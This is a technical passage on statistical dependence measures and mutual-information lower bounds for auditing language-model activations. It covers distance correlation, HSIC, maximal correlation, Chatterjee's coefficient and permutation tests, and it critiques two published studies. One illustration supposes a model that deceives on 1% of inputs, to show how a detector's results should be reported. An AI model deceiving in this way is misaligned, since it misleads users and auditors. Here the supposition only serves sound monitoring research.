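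The distance correlation is below 1 here even though X determines Y. Székely and colleagues prove that a sample reaches 1 only if one variable is a shifted, rescaled and rotated copy of the other. |X| equals 1 − Y, so it is such a copy, and taking the absolute value raises the distance correlation with Y from 0.669 to 1 without adding any information about Y. Distance correlation therefore doesn't obey the data-processing inequality, and a rise from one layer to the next may mean only that the network has rearranged the activations.

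An equivalent definition of distance covariance shows why it is zero only when X and Y are independent. The characteristic function of a distribution is the average of $e^{i t\cdot x}$ for each frequency t, and it determines the distribution completely. Distance covariance is the squared difference between the joint characteristic function of X and Y and the product of their separate ones, weighted and integrated over all frequencies. The weight is positive at every frequency, so the integral is zero only if the two functions agree, which means that X and Y are independent.

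This guarantee does not cover how large the value is under dependence. Basile, Acevedo and colleagues (2024), in *Intrinsic Dimension Correlation*, placed 5,000 points on a spiral and found a distance correlation of 0.02 between the two coordinates, compared with 0.00 for two independent coordinates. A test might still distinguish these values, but 0.02 is too small to suggest that the points all lie on one curve.

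### HSIC and the comparison of two clouds

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, follows almost the same recipe with similarities in place of distances. A kernel k(x, x′) assigns a similarity to every two activations, and a second kernel does the same for labels. The most common choice for activations is the Gaussian kernel,

$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

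where the bandwidth σ sets how far apart two activations can be and still count as similar. Double-centre both tables of similarities, multiply matching entries and average. There is no normalisation step.

For the three-point example with σ = 1, the similarity is 1 between equal activations, 0.607 between 0 and either +1 or −1, and 0.135 between +1 and −1. If the label kernel is 1 for equal labels and 0 otherwise, HSIC is 0.044. HSIC has no fixed scale, so this value means little by itself. Dividing it as in step 4 above gives centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 0.38 here.

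With a binary label, both measures reduce to a comparison of two clouds of activations: those recorded when the behaviour occurs, X₁, and those recorded when it doesn't, X₀. If the behaviour has frequency p, the centred label distance is −2(y − p)(y′ − p). Substituting this into step 3 gives

$$\mathrm{dCov}^2=2p^2(1-p)^2\,\big(2\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X_1-X_0\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X_1-X_1'\rVert-\mathbb{E}\lVert X_0-X_0'\rVert\big)$$

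The primes mark a second, independent draw from the same cloud. The quantity in the large brackets is the energy distance, which is twice the average distance between the clouds minus the average distance within each cloud. In the three-point example it is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1, and multiplying it by 2p²(1 − p)² = 1/8 gives the distance covariance.

HSIC with the same label kernel equals the same factor times the squared maximum mean discrepancy, MMD:

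$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}\,k(X_1,X_1')+\mathbb{E}\,k(X_0,X_0')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X_1,X_0)$$

The factor shrinks quickly as a behaviour becomes rarer, from 0.125 for a balanced label to about 0.0002 for a behaviour that occurs on 1% of inputs. Raw HSIC values from datasets with different base rates are therefore not comparable.

Statisticians developed the distance-based measures and machine-learning researchers developed the kernel-based ones, and how the two were related remained an open question for some years. *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing* (2012) showed that every suitable distance has a matching kernel that gives the same measure. *Hypothesis Testing Using Pairwise Distances and Associated Kernels* (Sejdinovic, Gretton and colleagues, 2012) adds that the usual energy distance corresponds to one member of a family of kernels, and that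 other members can give more powerful tests.

MMD also shows which kernels make zero equivalent to independence. A kernel implicitly maps each activation to a list of features, possibly an infinite one, and MMD is the distance between the two clouds' average features:

- With a linear kernel, k(x, x′) = x·x′, the features are the coordinates themselves. MMD is then the distance between the class means, so it is zero exactly when the equal-means condition holds and a linear probe fails.
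- With the quadratic kernel (1 + x·x′)², the features are the inputs of a quadratic probe, so MMD is zero exactly when that probe fails completely.
- With a Gaussian kernel, the average features determine the whole distribution, so MMD is zero only if the two clouds have the same distribution.

Kernels with this last property are called characteristic. When both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero only if the two variables are independent. If the label is binary, the same-or-different kernel is sufficient for the label.

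In practice, HSIC's sensitivity to nonlinear dependence depends on the bandwidth. Raising σ from 1 to 10 in the three-point example reduces HSIC from 0.044 to about 0.000009. For a linear code, in which the activation equals the label, HSIC at σ = 10 is 0.00125, more than 130 times as large, because a wide Gaussian kernel is nearly linear. Székely and colleagues prove that, for a class of measures that includes HSIC with Gaussian kernels, the normalised measure tends to the squared Pearson correlation as the data shrink relative to the kernel. They chose the weight in distance covariance to avoid this, which is why distance correlation has no bandwidth to set.

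A very narrow kernel fails in the opposite way, because every activation is similar only to itself. The usual compromise is to set σ to the median pairwise distance, which is 1 in the three-point example. An experimenter can also try several bandwidths and keep the largest normalised value, provided the significance test repeats the whole search.

Even a characteristic kernel can give a value too small to detect. Suppose the activation records ten independent fair coins as −1 or +1, and the label depends on their product. The squared MMD is about 0.0009 with σ = 1 and about 2 × 10⁻¹³ with the median rule. Both values are nonzero, as a characteristic kernel guarantees, but no realistic sample could distinguish the second from zero.

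### Maximal correlation and Chatterjee's coefficient

Distance correlation and HSIC depend on geometry. Maximal correlation doesn't. As Calmon, Varia and colleagues (2013), in *Bounds on inference*, define it, it is the largest Pearson correlation between any function of X and any function of Y:

$$\rho_m(X;Y)=\max_{f,g}\ \mathrm{Corr}\big(f(X),g(Y)\big)$$

A binary label has only two values, so every non-constant function of it is a rescaled copy of Y, and only f needs searching. The best f is the conditional probability of the behaviour given the activation. This gives

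$$\rho_m^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(P(Y=1\mid X)\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

which is the share of the label's variance that activations can explain. De Plaen, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Dependence Minimization*, use the same link between maximal correlation and explained variance to train networks whose features are independent of one another.

In the three-point example, f(X) = −|X| matches the label perfectly, so the maximal correlation is 1. Flipping 10% of the labels at random would make the label's conditional probability 0.9 or 0.1, the explained share of its variance 0.64, and the maximal correlation 0.8. Calmon and colleagues also prove that maximal correlation obeys the data-processing inequality. For a binary label, maximal correlation is never smaller than distance correlation, which measures the same explained variation but gives less weight to the parts that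 have little effect on the distances.

The maximum correlation between the labels and any function f of the activations is hard to estimate. If all the activations in a sample are distinct, some f matches their labels exactly, so the sample maximum is always 1. An experimenter therefore has to restrict f, train it on one part of the data and compute the correlation on another, which is the same as training and testing a nonlinear probe. Apart from sampling error, the held-out correlation cannot exceed the true maximum, so a low value may just mean that the probe was poor.

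Sourav Chatterjee, a statistician, proposed a coefficient in 2021 that needs no training when X is a single number. Gao and Li (2024), in *A family of Chatterjee's correlation coefficients and their properties*, set out the procedure: sort the examples by X, replace each Y with its rank, add up the jumps between neighbouring ranks, and compare the total with what independence would give. With a binary label, the only jumps are the places where the label changes along the sorted list. If the sample has n₁ positives, n₀ negatives and C changes, the coefficient is

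$$\xi_n=1-\frac{n\,C}{2\,n_1n_0}$$

In a sample of 1,000 examples that matches the three-point distribution exactly, sorting puts 250 negatives first, then 500 positives, then 250 negatives. The label changes only twice, so the coefficient is 0.996, and it tends to 1 as the sample grows. Random labels would change about 500 times and give a coefficient near 0. The population coefficient is 0 only if X and Y are independent and 1 only if Y is a function of X. For a binary label, it equals the squared maximal correlation.

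Chatterjee's rank correlation is quick to compute and easy to interpret, but it is not a very sensitive test. Shi, Drton and Han (2020), in *On the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation*, proved that it needs stronger dependence than three older rank measures do to detect anything in large samples. *On boosting the power of Chatterjee's rank correlation* (2021) aims to make it more sensitive by comparing each example with several neighbours to its right instead of one. Yin (2026), in *A Modified Dependence Measure Related to Chatterjee's Rank Correlation*, reports a variant with fewer false alarms in simulations.

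A more basic problem is that activations are vectors, which have no natural order to sort by. Sorting by one neuron at a time would miss an XOR of two neurons completely. Comparing each activation's label with that of its nearest neighbour extends the idea to vectors, but the result then depends again on the choice of distance. If most of the variation in the activations is unrelated to the behaviour, nearest neighbours will mostly be similar in ways that are also unrelated to it.

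### Permutation tests

A sample value above zero is no evidence of dependence until we know what values independence would produce. A permutation test finds out from the data:

1. Compute the measure on the real pairs of activations and labels.
2. Shuffle the labels among the examples and leave the activations in place. This keeps the number of positives and breaks any link with the activations.
3. Recompute the measure.
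4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 S times, and count the number L of shuffles whose value is at least as large as the real one. The p-value is

$$p=\frac{L+1}{S+1}$$

If activations and labels are independent, the real pairing is equivalent to another random shuffle, so it is no more likely than the others to rank near the top. A p-value of 0.01 means that a result this extreme would occur in at most 1% of datasets in which the two are independent. Basile and colleagues, who use this formula with 100 shuffles, describe the p-value as the probability that the two datasets are uncorrelated. This is a common mistake, since the calculation assumes independence. The p-value also doesn't measure the strength of the dependence. In a large enough sample, dependence too weak to be useful to a monitor can have a tiny p-value.

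The shuffles must preserve the structure of the examples. If the data contain ten paraphrases of each prompt, the experimenter should shuffle them as whole groups, because the ten labels are not independent. If topic predicts the behaviour, shuffling only within each topic will test whether activations predict the behaviour beyond what topic alone predicts.

Auditors usually test many layers, which makes false alarms likely. With 32 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 81%. Neighbouring layers carry similar activations, so the real chance is lower, but still well above 5%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold to 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. A test with 100 shuffles cannot produce a p-value below 1/101, so no layer could reach this threshold, however strong the dependence, and at least 639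 shuffles are needed.

A less conservative correction uses the same shuffled labels for every layer and records only the largest dependence value across layers. After many shuffles, the experimenter compares each layer's real value with the distribution of these maxima. If the layers' values are strongly correlated across shuffles, testing more layers raises the significance threshold only slightly, because their maximum behaves almost like a single test. The measure must have a comparable scale at every layer, so distance correlation suits this procedure better than raw HSIC. The same procedure can correct for a search over bandwidths or token positions.

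### What goes wrong in high dimension

In a space with thousands of independent noise coordinates, all examples are nearly the same distance apart. Suppose that the distances are exactly equal and half the labels are positive. The four steps then give

$$\mathrm{dCor}^2=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

whatever the labels are. Distance correlation is about 0.32 with 100 examples and 0.18 with 1,000. An auditor could easily mistake 0.32 for a moderate nonlinear relation, when the same value would result from labels assigned by coin flips (as long as half came up heads).

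The bias comes from the diagonal of each table, where an example's distance to itself is always zero. Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, give the standard correction, known as U-centring. It sets the diagonal to zero after centring and adjusts the divisors elsewhere:

$$\tilde a_{kl}=a_{kl}-\frac{\sum_j a_{kj}}{n-2}-\frac{\sum_i a_{il}}{n-2}+\frac{\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}}{(n-1)(n-2)}\qquad(k\neq l)$$

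When all the distances are equal, every corrected entry is zero, and so is the covariance. In ordinary samples, the corrected covariance is sometimes slightly negative. A permutation test would also protect the auditor from the bias, because the covariances computed on shuffled data have the same bias as the observed one.

The correction does nothing for a second problem, which is loss of power. In high dimension the distance-based measures, like a linear probe, come to depend mainly on the difference between class means. Consider two activations whose noise coordinates alone put them a distance r apart, and whose informative coordinate differs by u. Their distance is

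$$\sqrt{r^2+u^2}\approx r+\frac{u^2}{2r}-\frac{u^4}{8r^3}$$

When r is large, the informative coordinate contributes mainly through the u² term. An energy distance built from squared distances equals twice the squared distance between the class means, so the u² term contributes nothing when the means are equal. A nonlinear code can then be detected only through the much smaller u⁴ term.

Adding 4,095 coordinates of independent standard normal noise to a three-point code in one coordinate reduces the energy distance between the classes from 1 to roughly 0.000001. With 1,000 balanced examples, the sampling noise in the estimate is about 0.004, and reducing it to the size of the signal would take around four million examples. A linear code that puts 0 or 1 in the same coordinate, with the same noise, gives an energy distance of about 0.011, some ten thousand times that of the three-point code.

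Chakraborty and Zhang prove that, as dimension grows, the ordinary energy distance detects only differences in the means and total variance of two samples. They also cite a 2018 proof by Zhu and colleagues that distance covariance and HSIC measure only linear dependence between individual coordinates when dimension grows but the number of examples stays fixed. *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014) reaches a similar conclusion from experiments, and argues that earlier reports of good performance relied on comparisons that became easier as coordinates were added.

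The coordinates of real activations are strongly correlated rather than independent as in this theory, so distances vary more and the loss of power is probably smaller. But a few coordinates are often far larger than the rest. A coordinate 100 times as large as the others contributes 10,000 times as much to a squared distance, so distance correlation may depend on little besides that coordinate.

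Standardising every coordinate to unit variance stops high-variance coordinates from dominating the distance, but it also amplifies coordinates that contain only noise. Chakraborty and Zhang instead redefine the distance so that coordinates contribute in small groups. Their measure can detect nonlinear dependence within a group even when there are thousands of groups, and the computation it requires grows only linearly with dimension. It would still miss an XOR between two neurons in different groups. It would also be poor at detecting a slab whose direction is spread thinly over all the neurons, because each group would contain only a little of the signal.

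For activations, the most promising remedy is probably to learn a few projections first, as one solver of the BlueDot puzzle did. An auditor could learn them on half of the data, then run a permutation test of distance correlation on the other half. The p-value stays valid because the labels in the second half were not used to choose the projections. However, the test can then detect only dependence that the projections preserve, so a negative result is less general than one from a test on the full activations.

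### Two uses on language models

*HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) uses HSIC to detect hallucinations in language models. (This is Anwoy Chatterjee, not the statistician behind the rank coefficient.) The hypothesis is that when a model hallucinates, the internal representation of its answer depends less on that of the prompt. For each answer, HIDE selects up to 20 keywords from the prompt and the same number from the output. X is the middle-layer activation at a prompt keyword, and Y is the activation at an output keyword rather than a behaviour label. HIDE flags the answer if an HSIC-like score for X and Y is low.

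The experiments covered six open models, with three to nine billion parameters, and four question-answering datasets. Averaged over the datasets, HIDE's AUROC ranged from 0.69 to 0.74 depending on the model. Its best result on SQuAD, where the answer appears in a given passage, was 0.80. On average, it beat the best method that needs only one generated answer by about 29% in relative terms. But on the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, a simple energy score computed from the model's output averaged 0.77, compared with 0.73 for HIDE.

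These results show that the score predicts which answers are wrong, but not that it measures dependence. HSIC requires paired samples, such as an activation and the label of the same example. HIDE selects prompt and output keywords independently, so the third keyword in one list has no particular connection to the third in the other. Dependence between two variables is not well defined unless their values are paired.

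The formula raises a more serious doubt. The standard unbiased estimator needs at least four examples, and many answers are shorter than that, so the experimenters replaced its divisors with ones that work for any number of keywords n. They report that ordinary HSIC never exceeded 3 × 10⁻¹¹ for Llama-3-8B on two datasets. Values that small imply that the kernel gave nearly every pair of activations a similarity of 1. If all the similarities equal 1, the unbiased estimator gives 0, but the modified score becomes

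$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}$$

This value depends only on the number of keywords. It is 0 for one keyword, 0.25 for two, 0.122 for seven and 0.109 for eight. The reported scores also span 0 to 0.25, and the average threshold for flagging an answer was 0.12. In this regime, the rule flags answers with one keyword or with eight or more.

HIDE may therefore mostly measure answer length, at least in those settings. Length could easily predict the correctness labels, because the experimenters scored each answer by its similarity to a short reference, and a rambling answer would score badly even if it contained the right fact. If HIDE does mostly measure length, that would also explain why its performance barely changed with the layer, or with the bandwidth setting over six orders of magnitude. Chatterjee and colleagues did not include answer length as a baseline, which would be the obvious way to test this.

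Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information*, used HSIC as a stand-in for mutual information in models trained to reason step by step. For 100 maths problems, they computed HSIC between the last-layer activation at each reasoning step and the activation the model produces when it reads the reference answer, using Gaussian kernels with bandwidths between 50 and 400. HSIC jumped at a few steps. These "information peaks" made up between 0.5% and 4.8% of steps, depending on the model, and often coincided with words such as "So", "Hmm" and "Wait".

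The study then prevented the models from generating these words. Accuracy on maths benchmarks fell substantially, while blocking the same number of other tokens barely changed it. This evidence comes from an intervention, so it does not depend on what HSIC measured. It would be stronger if the control tokens were as common as "So" and "Let", since blocking a token that a model rarely generates has little effect.

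The claim that the peaks contain more information about the answer has much weaker support. Mutual information is defined over a distribution of problems, but each published curve follows a single problem, where the step and the answer each have one fixed activation. Qian and colleagues do not specify which n examples they use to compute the kernel tables. With a Gaussian kernel, their stated estimator cannot exceed 1, but they report averages as high as 4.04, so they must have used a different calculation or scaling.

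The study's theorems don't close this gap, because they relate a model's error rate to true mutual information, summed over steps so that each step counts only for information that earlier steps did not contain. A jump in HSIC could reflect a change in geometry, or information that was present all along. When a model always picks its most likely next token, the prompt determines every later activation. By the data-processing inequality, the whole chain of reasoning then contains no more information about the answer than the prompt does. Reasoning can still make the answer easier to extract without adding information, and HSIC might partly reflect that.

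The table compares the measures for a binary label. All of them can give a bound on mutual information in bits, but none gives the mutual information itself.

| Measure | What it detects best | Range | Three-point example | Cost for n examples | Conversion to bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance correlation (from energy distance) | Differences between the clouds that show up in overall distances, especially in their means | 0 to 1 | 0.669 | n² distances | Lower bound |
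| HSIC with a Gaussian kernel (from MMD) | Differences at about the scale of the bandwidth | 0 upwards, never above 1 | 0.044 at σ = 1 | n² similarities for each bandwidth | Lower bound |
| Maximal correlation | Any relation that a trained function can find | 0 to 1 | 1 | Training a nonlinear probe, plus held-out data | Lower and upper bounds |
| Chatterjee's coefficient | Labels that change rarely as a single number increases | 0 to 1 in the population, sometimes negative in samples | 1 | One sort, about n log n steps | Lower and upper bounds, for a single number |

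## Lower bounds on mutual information that hold for every distribution

Computing I(X;Y) exactly requires the true probability of the behaviour given every possible activation, which nobody knows for a real model. An auditor can instead use a classifier's error rate, a probe's cross-entropy or a dependence measure to derive a lower bound, in bits, on the information the activations contain about the behaviour. These bounds hold for every distribution. All values below are population values, the ones an unlimited sample would give.

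The behaviour has frequency p, and its true probability given activation x is η(x). The binary entropy h(q) is the entropy in bits of an event with probability q, so H(Y) = h(p).

### From a classifier's errors

A classifier's output Ŷ is a function of the activation, so by the data-processing inequality

$$I(\hat Y;Y)\le I(X;Y)$$

The left-hand side depends only on the confusion matrix, the table of how often each output occurs with each label. In the three-point example, the best single threshold predicts Y = 1 whenever X is above −0.5:

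| | Y = 1 | Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Output 0 | 0 | 1/4 |

When the output is 0, the label is certainly 0. When the output is 1, which happens three quarters of the time, the label is 1 with probability 2/3 and has an entropy of 0.918 bits. H(Y|Ŷ) is therefore 0.689 bits, and the bound is 1 − 0.689 = 0.311 bits.

The bound equals I(X;Y) when all activations with the same classifier output have the same probability of the behaviour. A classifier with two thresholds meets this condition, unlike the single-threshold classifier, so its confusion matrix gives the full 1 bit.

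Many papers publish an accuracy but no confusion matrix. Fano's inequality covers this case. Let ε be the error rate. Once the output is known, learning the label is the same as learning whether the classifier was wrong, so H(Y|Ŷ) equals the entropy of the error given the output. That cannot exceed h(ε), the entropy of the error when the output is unknown. Therefore

$$I(X;Y)\ge H(Y)-h(\varepsilon)$$

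*Bayesian Error Based Sequences of Mutual Information Bounds* (Prasad, 2014) gives this form, which holds for labels of any frequency. With an error rate of 25% and a balanced label, it yields 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits. The bound also applies to a classifier that is right only 25% of the time, since reversing its output makes it right 75% of the time.

Textbooks often simplify Fano's inequality. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (Scarlett and Cevher, 2019) points out that the simplified version is useful for labels with many values but can't give a positive bound for binary labels.

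Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, calculate exactly how much information Fano's inequality loses. For a binary label, the loss is h(ε) minus the entropy of the error given the output, and it is zero only if the error rate is the same for both outputs. The single threshold loses 0.123 bits because it is wrong on a third of its positive outputs and none of its negative ones. They also show that a classifier with symmetric errors attains the bound for a balanced label, so accuracy alone can't give a tighter one.

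The loss is much more serious for rare behaviours. Suppose a model deceives on 1% of inputs, and a classifier flags every deceptive answer and an equal number of honest ones. Its error rate is 1%, the same as if it never flagged anything, so Fano's inequality gives h(0.01) − h(0.01) = 0 bits. The confusion matrix gives 0.061 bits, about three quarters of the label's entropy. A paper about a rare behaviour should therefore report the whole matrix.

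In the BlueDot network, where the country label was roughly balanced, the neural probe's accuracy of 0.96 implies at least 0.76 bits of information about country in the second hidden layer. This bound treats the measured accuracy as exact.

These inequalities give only lower bounds on mutual information, so they can't be used to show that it is low. Karim and colleagues wrongly conclude from Fano's inequality that a high error rate implies that a model's output contains little information about the correct answer. A model that answers every yes-or-no question wrongly has an error rate of 100%, but its answers completely determine the correct ones.

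The same point affects their test for information that a model holds but doesn't use. They subtract the information in the model's output from the information that a probe extracts. The difference is a lower bound on the unused information if the value used for the output is exact or too high. But they suggest estimating that value with Fano's inequality, which may make it too low and the difference too large. Calculating it from the output's full confusion matrix would avoid the problem.

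### From a probe's probabilities

A probe that outputs a probability q(x) gives a second kind of bound, the estimate H(Y) minus cross-entropy that Choi and colleagues use. To see how far it falls short, split the cross-entropy into two parts:

$$\text{cross-entropy}=H(Y\mid X)+\mathbb{E}\big[D(\eta(X)\,\|\,q(X))\big]$$

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two yes-or-no probabilities,

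$$D(a\,\|\,b)=a\log_2\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\log_2\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

It is never negative, and it is zero only when a = b. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(Y) gives

$$H(Y)-\text{cross-entropy}=I(X;Y)-\mathbb{E}\big[D(\eta(X)\,\|\,q(X))\big]$$

The estimate is therefore a lower bound, and it reaches I(X;Y) only if the probe outputs the true probability for every activation that occurs. In the three-point example, the best logistic probe on X always outputs one half, so the divergence is 1 bit at each point and the bound is 0. With a logistic probe on |X|, the bound approaches 1 bit as the probe's weights grow.

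The shortfall has two sources. The probe may discard information by giving the same score to activations with different probabilities of the behaviour. It may also be miscalibrated, so that its scores don't match how often the behaviour occurs among the inputs that receive them, but this doesn't reduce the information in the scores.

Miscalibration can greatly weaken the bound. Suppose the single threshold is overconfident and outputs 0.99 above −0.5 and 0.01 below. Each +1 then has a log loss of 6.6 bits, the cross-entropy is 1.67 bits, and the bound is −0.67 bits. Changing the two outputs to the true frequencies, 2/3 and 0, leaves the classifier's decisions the same but raises the bound to 0.311 bits, the value from the confusion matrix. Recalibrating a probe before computing this bound takes little computation and cannot lower the bound, at least in the population.

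Choi and colleagues also bound the shortfall when a linear probe separates a balanced label perfectly. They show that the estimate is within $e^{-d}$ nats of the truth, where d is the margin between the scores of the two classes. One step of their proof applies Jensen's inequality in the wrong direction, but a direct calculation gives the same result. If the probe considers the true label at least $e^{d}$ times as likely as the other on every input, its cross-entropy is at most

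$$\ln(1+e^{-d})<e^{-d}$$

At d = 5 the shortfall is less than 0.01 bits. Doubling the weights and the constant doubles d without changing any decision, so on separable data the shortfall depends mostly on how large the training procedure lets the weights become.

### From a correlation

Sometimes the only available number is a correlation between the label and some score, which may not be a probability at all. For a balanced label, this is enough. If a real-valued function f(X) has correlation r with Y, then

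$$I(X;Y)\ge F(|r|),\qquad F(t)=1-h\!\left(\frac{1+t}{2}\right)$$

This is in bits. In nats, the 1 becomes ln 2 and h uses natural logarithms.

The proof uses m(x) = 2η(x) − 1, which is +1 if activation x guarantees the behaviour, −1 if it rules the behaviour out, and 0 if the behaviour has probability one half given x.

1. Rescale f(X) to have mean 0 and variance 1, and recode the label as Z = 2Y − 1, which also has mean 0 and variance 1. Then r is the mean of f(X)Z, which equals the mean of f(X)m(X). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, r² is at most the mean of m(X)².
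2. An activation with a given value of m leaves h((1+m)/2) bits of uncertainty. The mutual information is therefore the mean of F(|m(X)|).
3. F has the expansion

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{\ln 2}\left(\frac{t^2}{2}+\frac{t^4}{12}+\frac{t^6}{30}+\dots\right)$$

Every coefficient is positive, so F is an increasing and convex function of t².

4. By Jensen's inequality, the mean of F(|m(X)|) is at least F evaluated at the root mean square of m(X). By step 1, that root mean square is at least |r|, and F is increasing, so the information is at least F(|r|).

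The Cauchy–Schwarz step is known in information theory. *Stochastic block model entropy and broadcasting on trees with survey* (2021) restates it from work by Evans and colleagues in 2000, for observations that are symmetric between the two labels. The argument above doesn't need that symmetry when the label is balanced.

When r is not zero, equality requires |m(X)| to be the same for every activation and f to be a rescaled copy of m. The first condition means that every activation is equally informative, although some may indicate the behaviour and others its absence. The noisy version of the three-point example meets both conditions. With 10% of the labels flipped, m is 0.8 at zero and −0.8 at ±1, and −|X| has correlation 0.8 with the label. The bound is F(0.8) = 0.531 bits, which equals the true mutual information.

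In the original example, X has correlation 0 with the label Y, so the bound is 0 bits. X² equals 1 − Y, so its correlation with Y is −1 and the bound is 1 bit. The correlation bound therefore depends on which function of X is used, but it gives no method for finding a good one.

For a balanced label, the correlation bound is always at least as high as the bound from Fano's inequality. If a classifier has accuracy a, the mean product of its output and the label, both coded as −1 and +1, is 2a − 1. The correlation r is this mean divided by the standard deviation of the output, which is at most 1, so |r| is at least |2a − 1|. Fano's bound is F(|2a − 1|), so the correlation bound F(|r|) is at least as high. The single threshold has correlation 0.577 with the label, which gives 0.256 bits, compared with 0.189 from Fano's inequality. Correlation also doesn't depend on the scale of a score, so the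 overconfident probe also gives 0.256 bits, whereas the bound from its cross-entropy was negative.

A continuous score may achieve a higher correlation than any yes-or-no output. *Maximal correlation under cardinality constraints* (2026) distinguishes the maximal correlation from a version restricted to two-valued functions, which can be smaller.

If r is the maximal correlation, there is an upper bound too. F is convex in t² and runs from 0 to 1, so F(t) is never more than t². Taking the mean over activations gives, for a balanced label,

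$$F(\rho_m)\le I(X;Y)\le\rho_m^2\ \text{ bits}$$

| Maximal correlation | Information is at least (bits) | Information is at most (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | 0.066 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0.390 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.714 | 0.81 |

The upper limit applies when activations are all or nothing, meaning that each input's activations either determine the label or give no information about it. If they determine the label for 64% of inputs, the maximal correlation is 0.8 and the information is 0.64 bits. The same two extremes appear in coding theory. *Extremes of Error Exponents* (2012) describes how, among symmetric binary channels that carry the same information, a channel that is equally reliable on every input has the lowest error rate, and one with the all-or-nothing pattern has the highest.

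When X is a single number, Chatterjee's coefficient converts to bits in the same way, because it equals the squared maximal correlation. In the three-point example, both limits are 1 bit.

An auditor can seldom use the upper bound, because it depends on the maximum correlation over all functions, and a trained probe gives only a lower bound on that maximum. Upper bounds based on error rates have the same weakness, since they need the lowest error that any classifier could achieve. *On Maximal Correlation, Mutual Information and Data Privacy* (2015) proves relations between maximal correlation and mutual information for more general variables. *A Sharp Mutual Information Bound for Binary Pairs* (2026) gives the best possible upper bound of a different type for two binary variables, but that bound also requires knowing the joint distribution.

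### From distance correlation and HSIC

Distance correlation needs no choice of function, and a short argument turns it into bits. For a binary label of any frequency, it cannot exceed the maximal correlation. With a balanced label, this gives

$$I(X;Y)\ge F(\mathrm{dCor}(X,Y))$$

This inequality doesn't seem to have a standard published statement, so the full proof follows. The proof also covers CKA, the normalised form of HSIC.

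Take the kernel's features for activation x, subtract each feature's mean and call the result φ(x). The product φ(x)·φ(x′) is then the double-centred similarity of two activations. For distance correlation, it is the double-centred distance with its sign reversed, by the equivalence between distances and kernels. Define

$$u=\mathbb{E}[(Y-p)\,\varphi(X)],\qquad v=p(1-p),\qquad K=\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(\varphi(X)\cdot\varphi(X'))^2\big]}$$

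where X′ is an independent copy of X. The vector u contains the covariance of the label with each feature, and v is the label's variance. With a binary label, the squared distance correlation and CKA both reduce to

$$R^2=\frac{|u|^2}{vK}$$

The function g(x) = u·φ(x) is known as the witness function. It tends to be high where activations with the behaviour are concentrated and low where activations without it are concentrated.

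1. The covariance of g(X) with Y is u·u = |u|².
2. No function of X has a correlation with Y above the maximal correlation ρ_m, so

$$|u|^2\le\rho_m\sqrt{v\,\mathrm{Var}(g(X))}$$

3. Let C be the covariance matrix of the features. The variance of g(X) is $u^{\top}Cu$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, this is at most |u|² times the root of the sum of the squared entries of C, and that root equals K. The variance is therefore at most K|u|².
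4. Substituting step 3 into step 2 and squaring gives |u|² ≤ ρ_m²vK, so R² ≤ ρ_m².

In the three-point example, the distance correlation of 0.669 gives a lower bound of 0.352 bits. CKA with σ = 1 is 0.38, which is already on the squared scale, so the bound uses its square root, 0.616, and gives 0.294 bits. Substituting CKA itself into F would give a valid but weaker bound.

Distance correlation does better here than any single threshold, and it detects the relation without training. But the bound it gives is only about a third of the true mutual information. Part of the reason is step 3, which is an equality only if all the features vary along one line. With distances or a Gaussian kernel, that requires the activation to take exactly two values. Except under independence, the whole bound is exact only if those two values are also equally likely. Real activations never meet this condition,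 so the bound in bits will always be too low for real models, sometimes by a great deal.

The three-point code with 4,095 added noise coordinates is an extreme case. The mutual information is still 1 bit, but the squared distance correlation is about 4 × 10⁻⁷, so the bound is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ bits, which is correct but too small to be useful. An auditor who wants a figure in bits would do better to use a trained probe, and keep distance correlation for testing whether there is any dependence.

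### From total variation

The last route measures how far the joint distribution of X and Y is from what independence would produce. Hall (2013), in *Correlation Distance and Bounds for Mutual Information*, calls this the correlation distance:

$$C=\sum_{x,y}\big|P(x,y)-P(x)P(y)\big|$$

For continuous activations, an integral replaces the sum over x. With a binary label, C is twice the mean of |η(X) − p|. If the label is also balanced, C equals the mean of |m(X)|, which is the total variation distance between the two clouds of activations. This distance is the largest difference, over all regions, between the fraction of one cloud that falls in a region and the fraction of the other cloud that falls in it. For a balanced label, C also equals 2a − 1, where a is the best accuracy any classifier could reach.

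Pinsker's inequality is the standard way to turn such a distance into information:

$$I(X;Y)\ge\tfrac12C^2\ \text{ nats}$$

Pinsker's bound comes from an inequality that holds for any two distributions. But mutual information compares a joint distribution with the product of its own marginals, and Hall uses this extra structure to prove a stronger bound for two binary variables, I ≥ F(C). Pinsker's bound is the first term in the expansion of F, so Hall's is larger whenever C is above zero.

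Hall's proof uses the fact that the four entries of a two-by-two table differ from their values under independence by C/4, with alternating signs. The proof fixes the marginals and varies C. Unless both marginals are balanced, the mutual information minus F(C) has a single stationary point, a minimum of zero at C = 0, so the mutual information is never less than F(C). When both marginals are balanced, the two are equal for every C.

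Hall's bound applies to binary variables, so we first convert the activation X to a yes-or-no output that is 1 when η(x) is above p. This output has the same correlation distance from Y as X does, so by the data processing inequality the bound also holds for X. For a balanced label, the bound is the same as Fano's inequality applied to the best possible classifier. It is exact when |m(X)| is constant.

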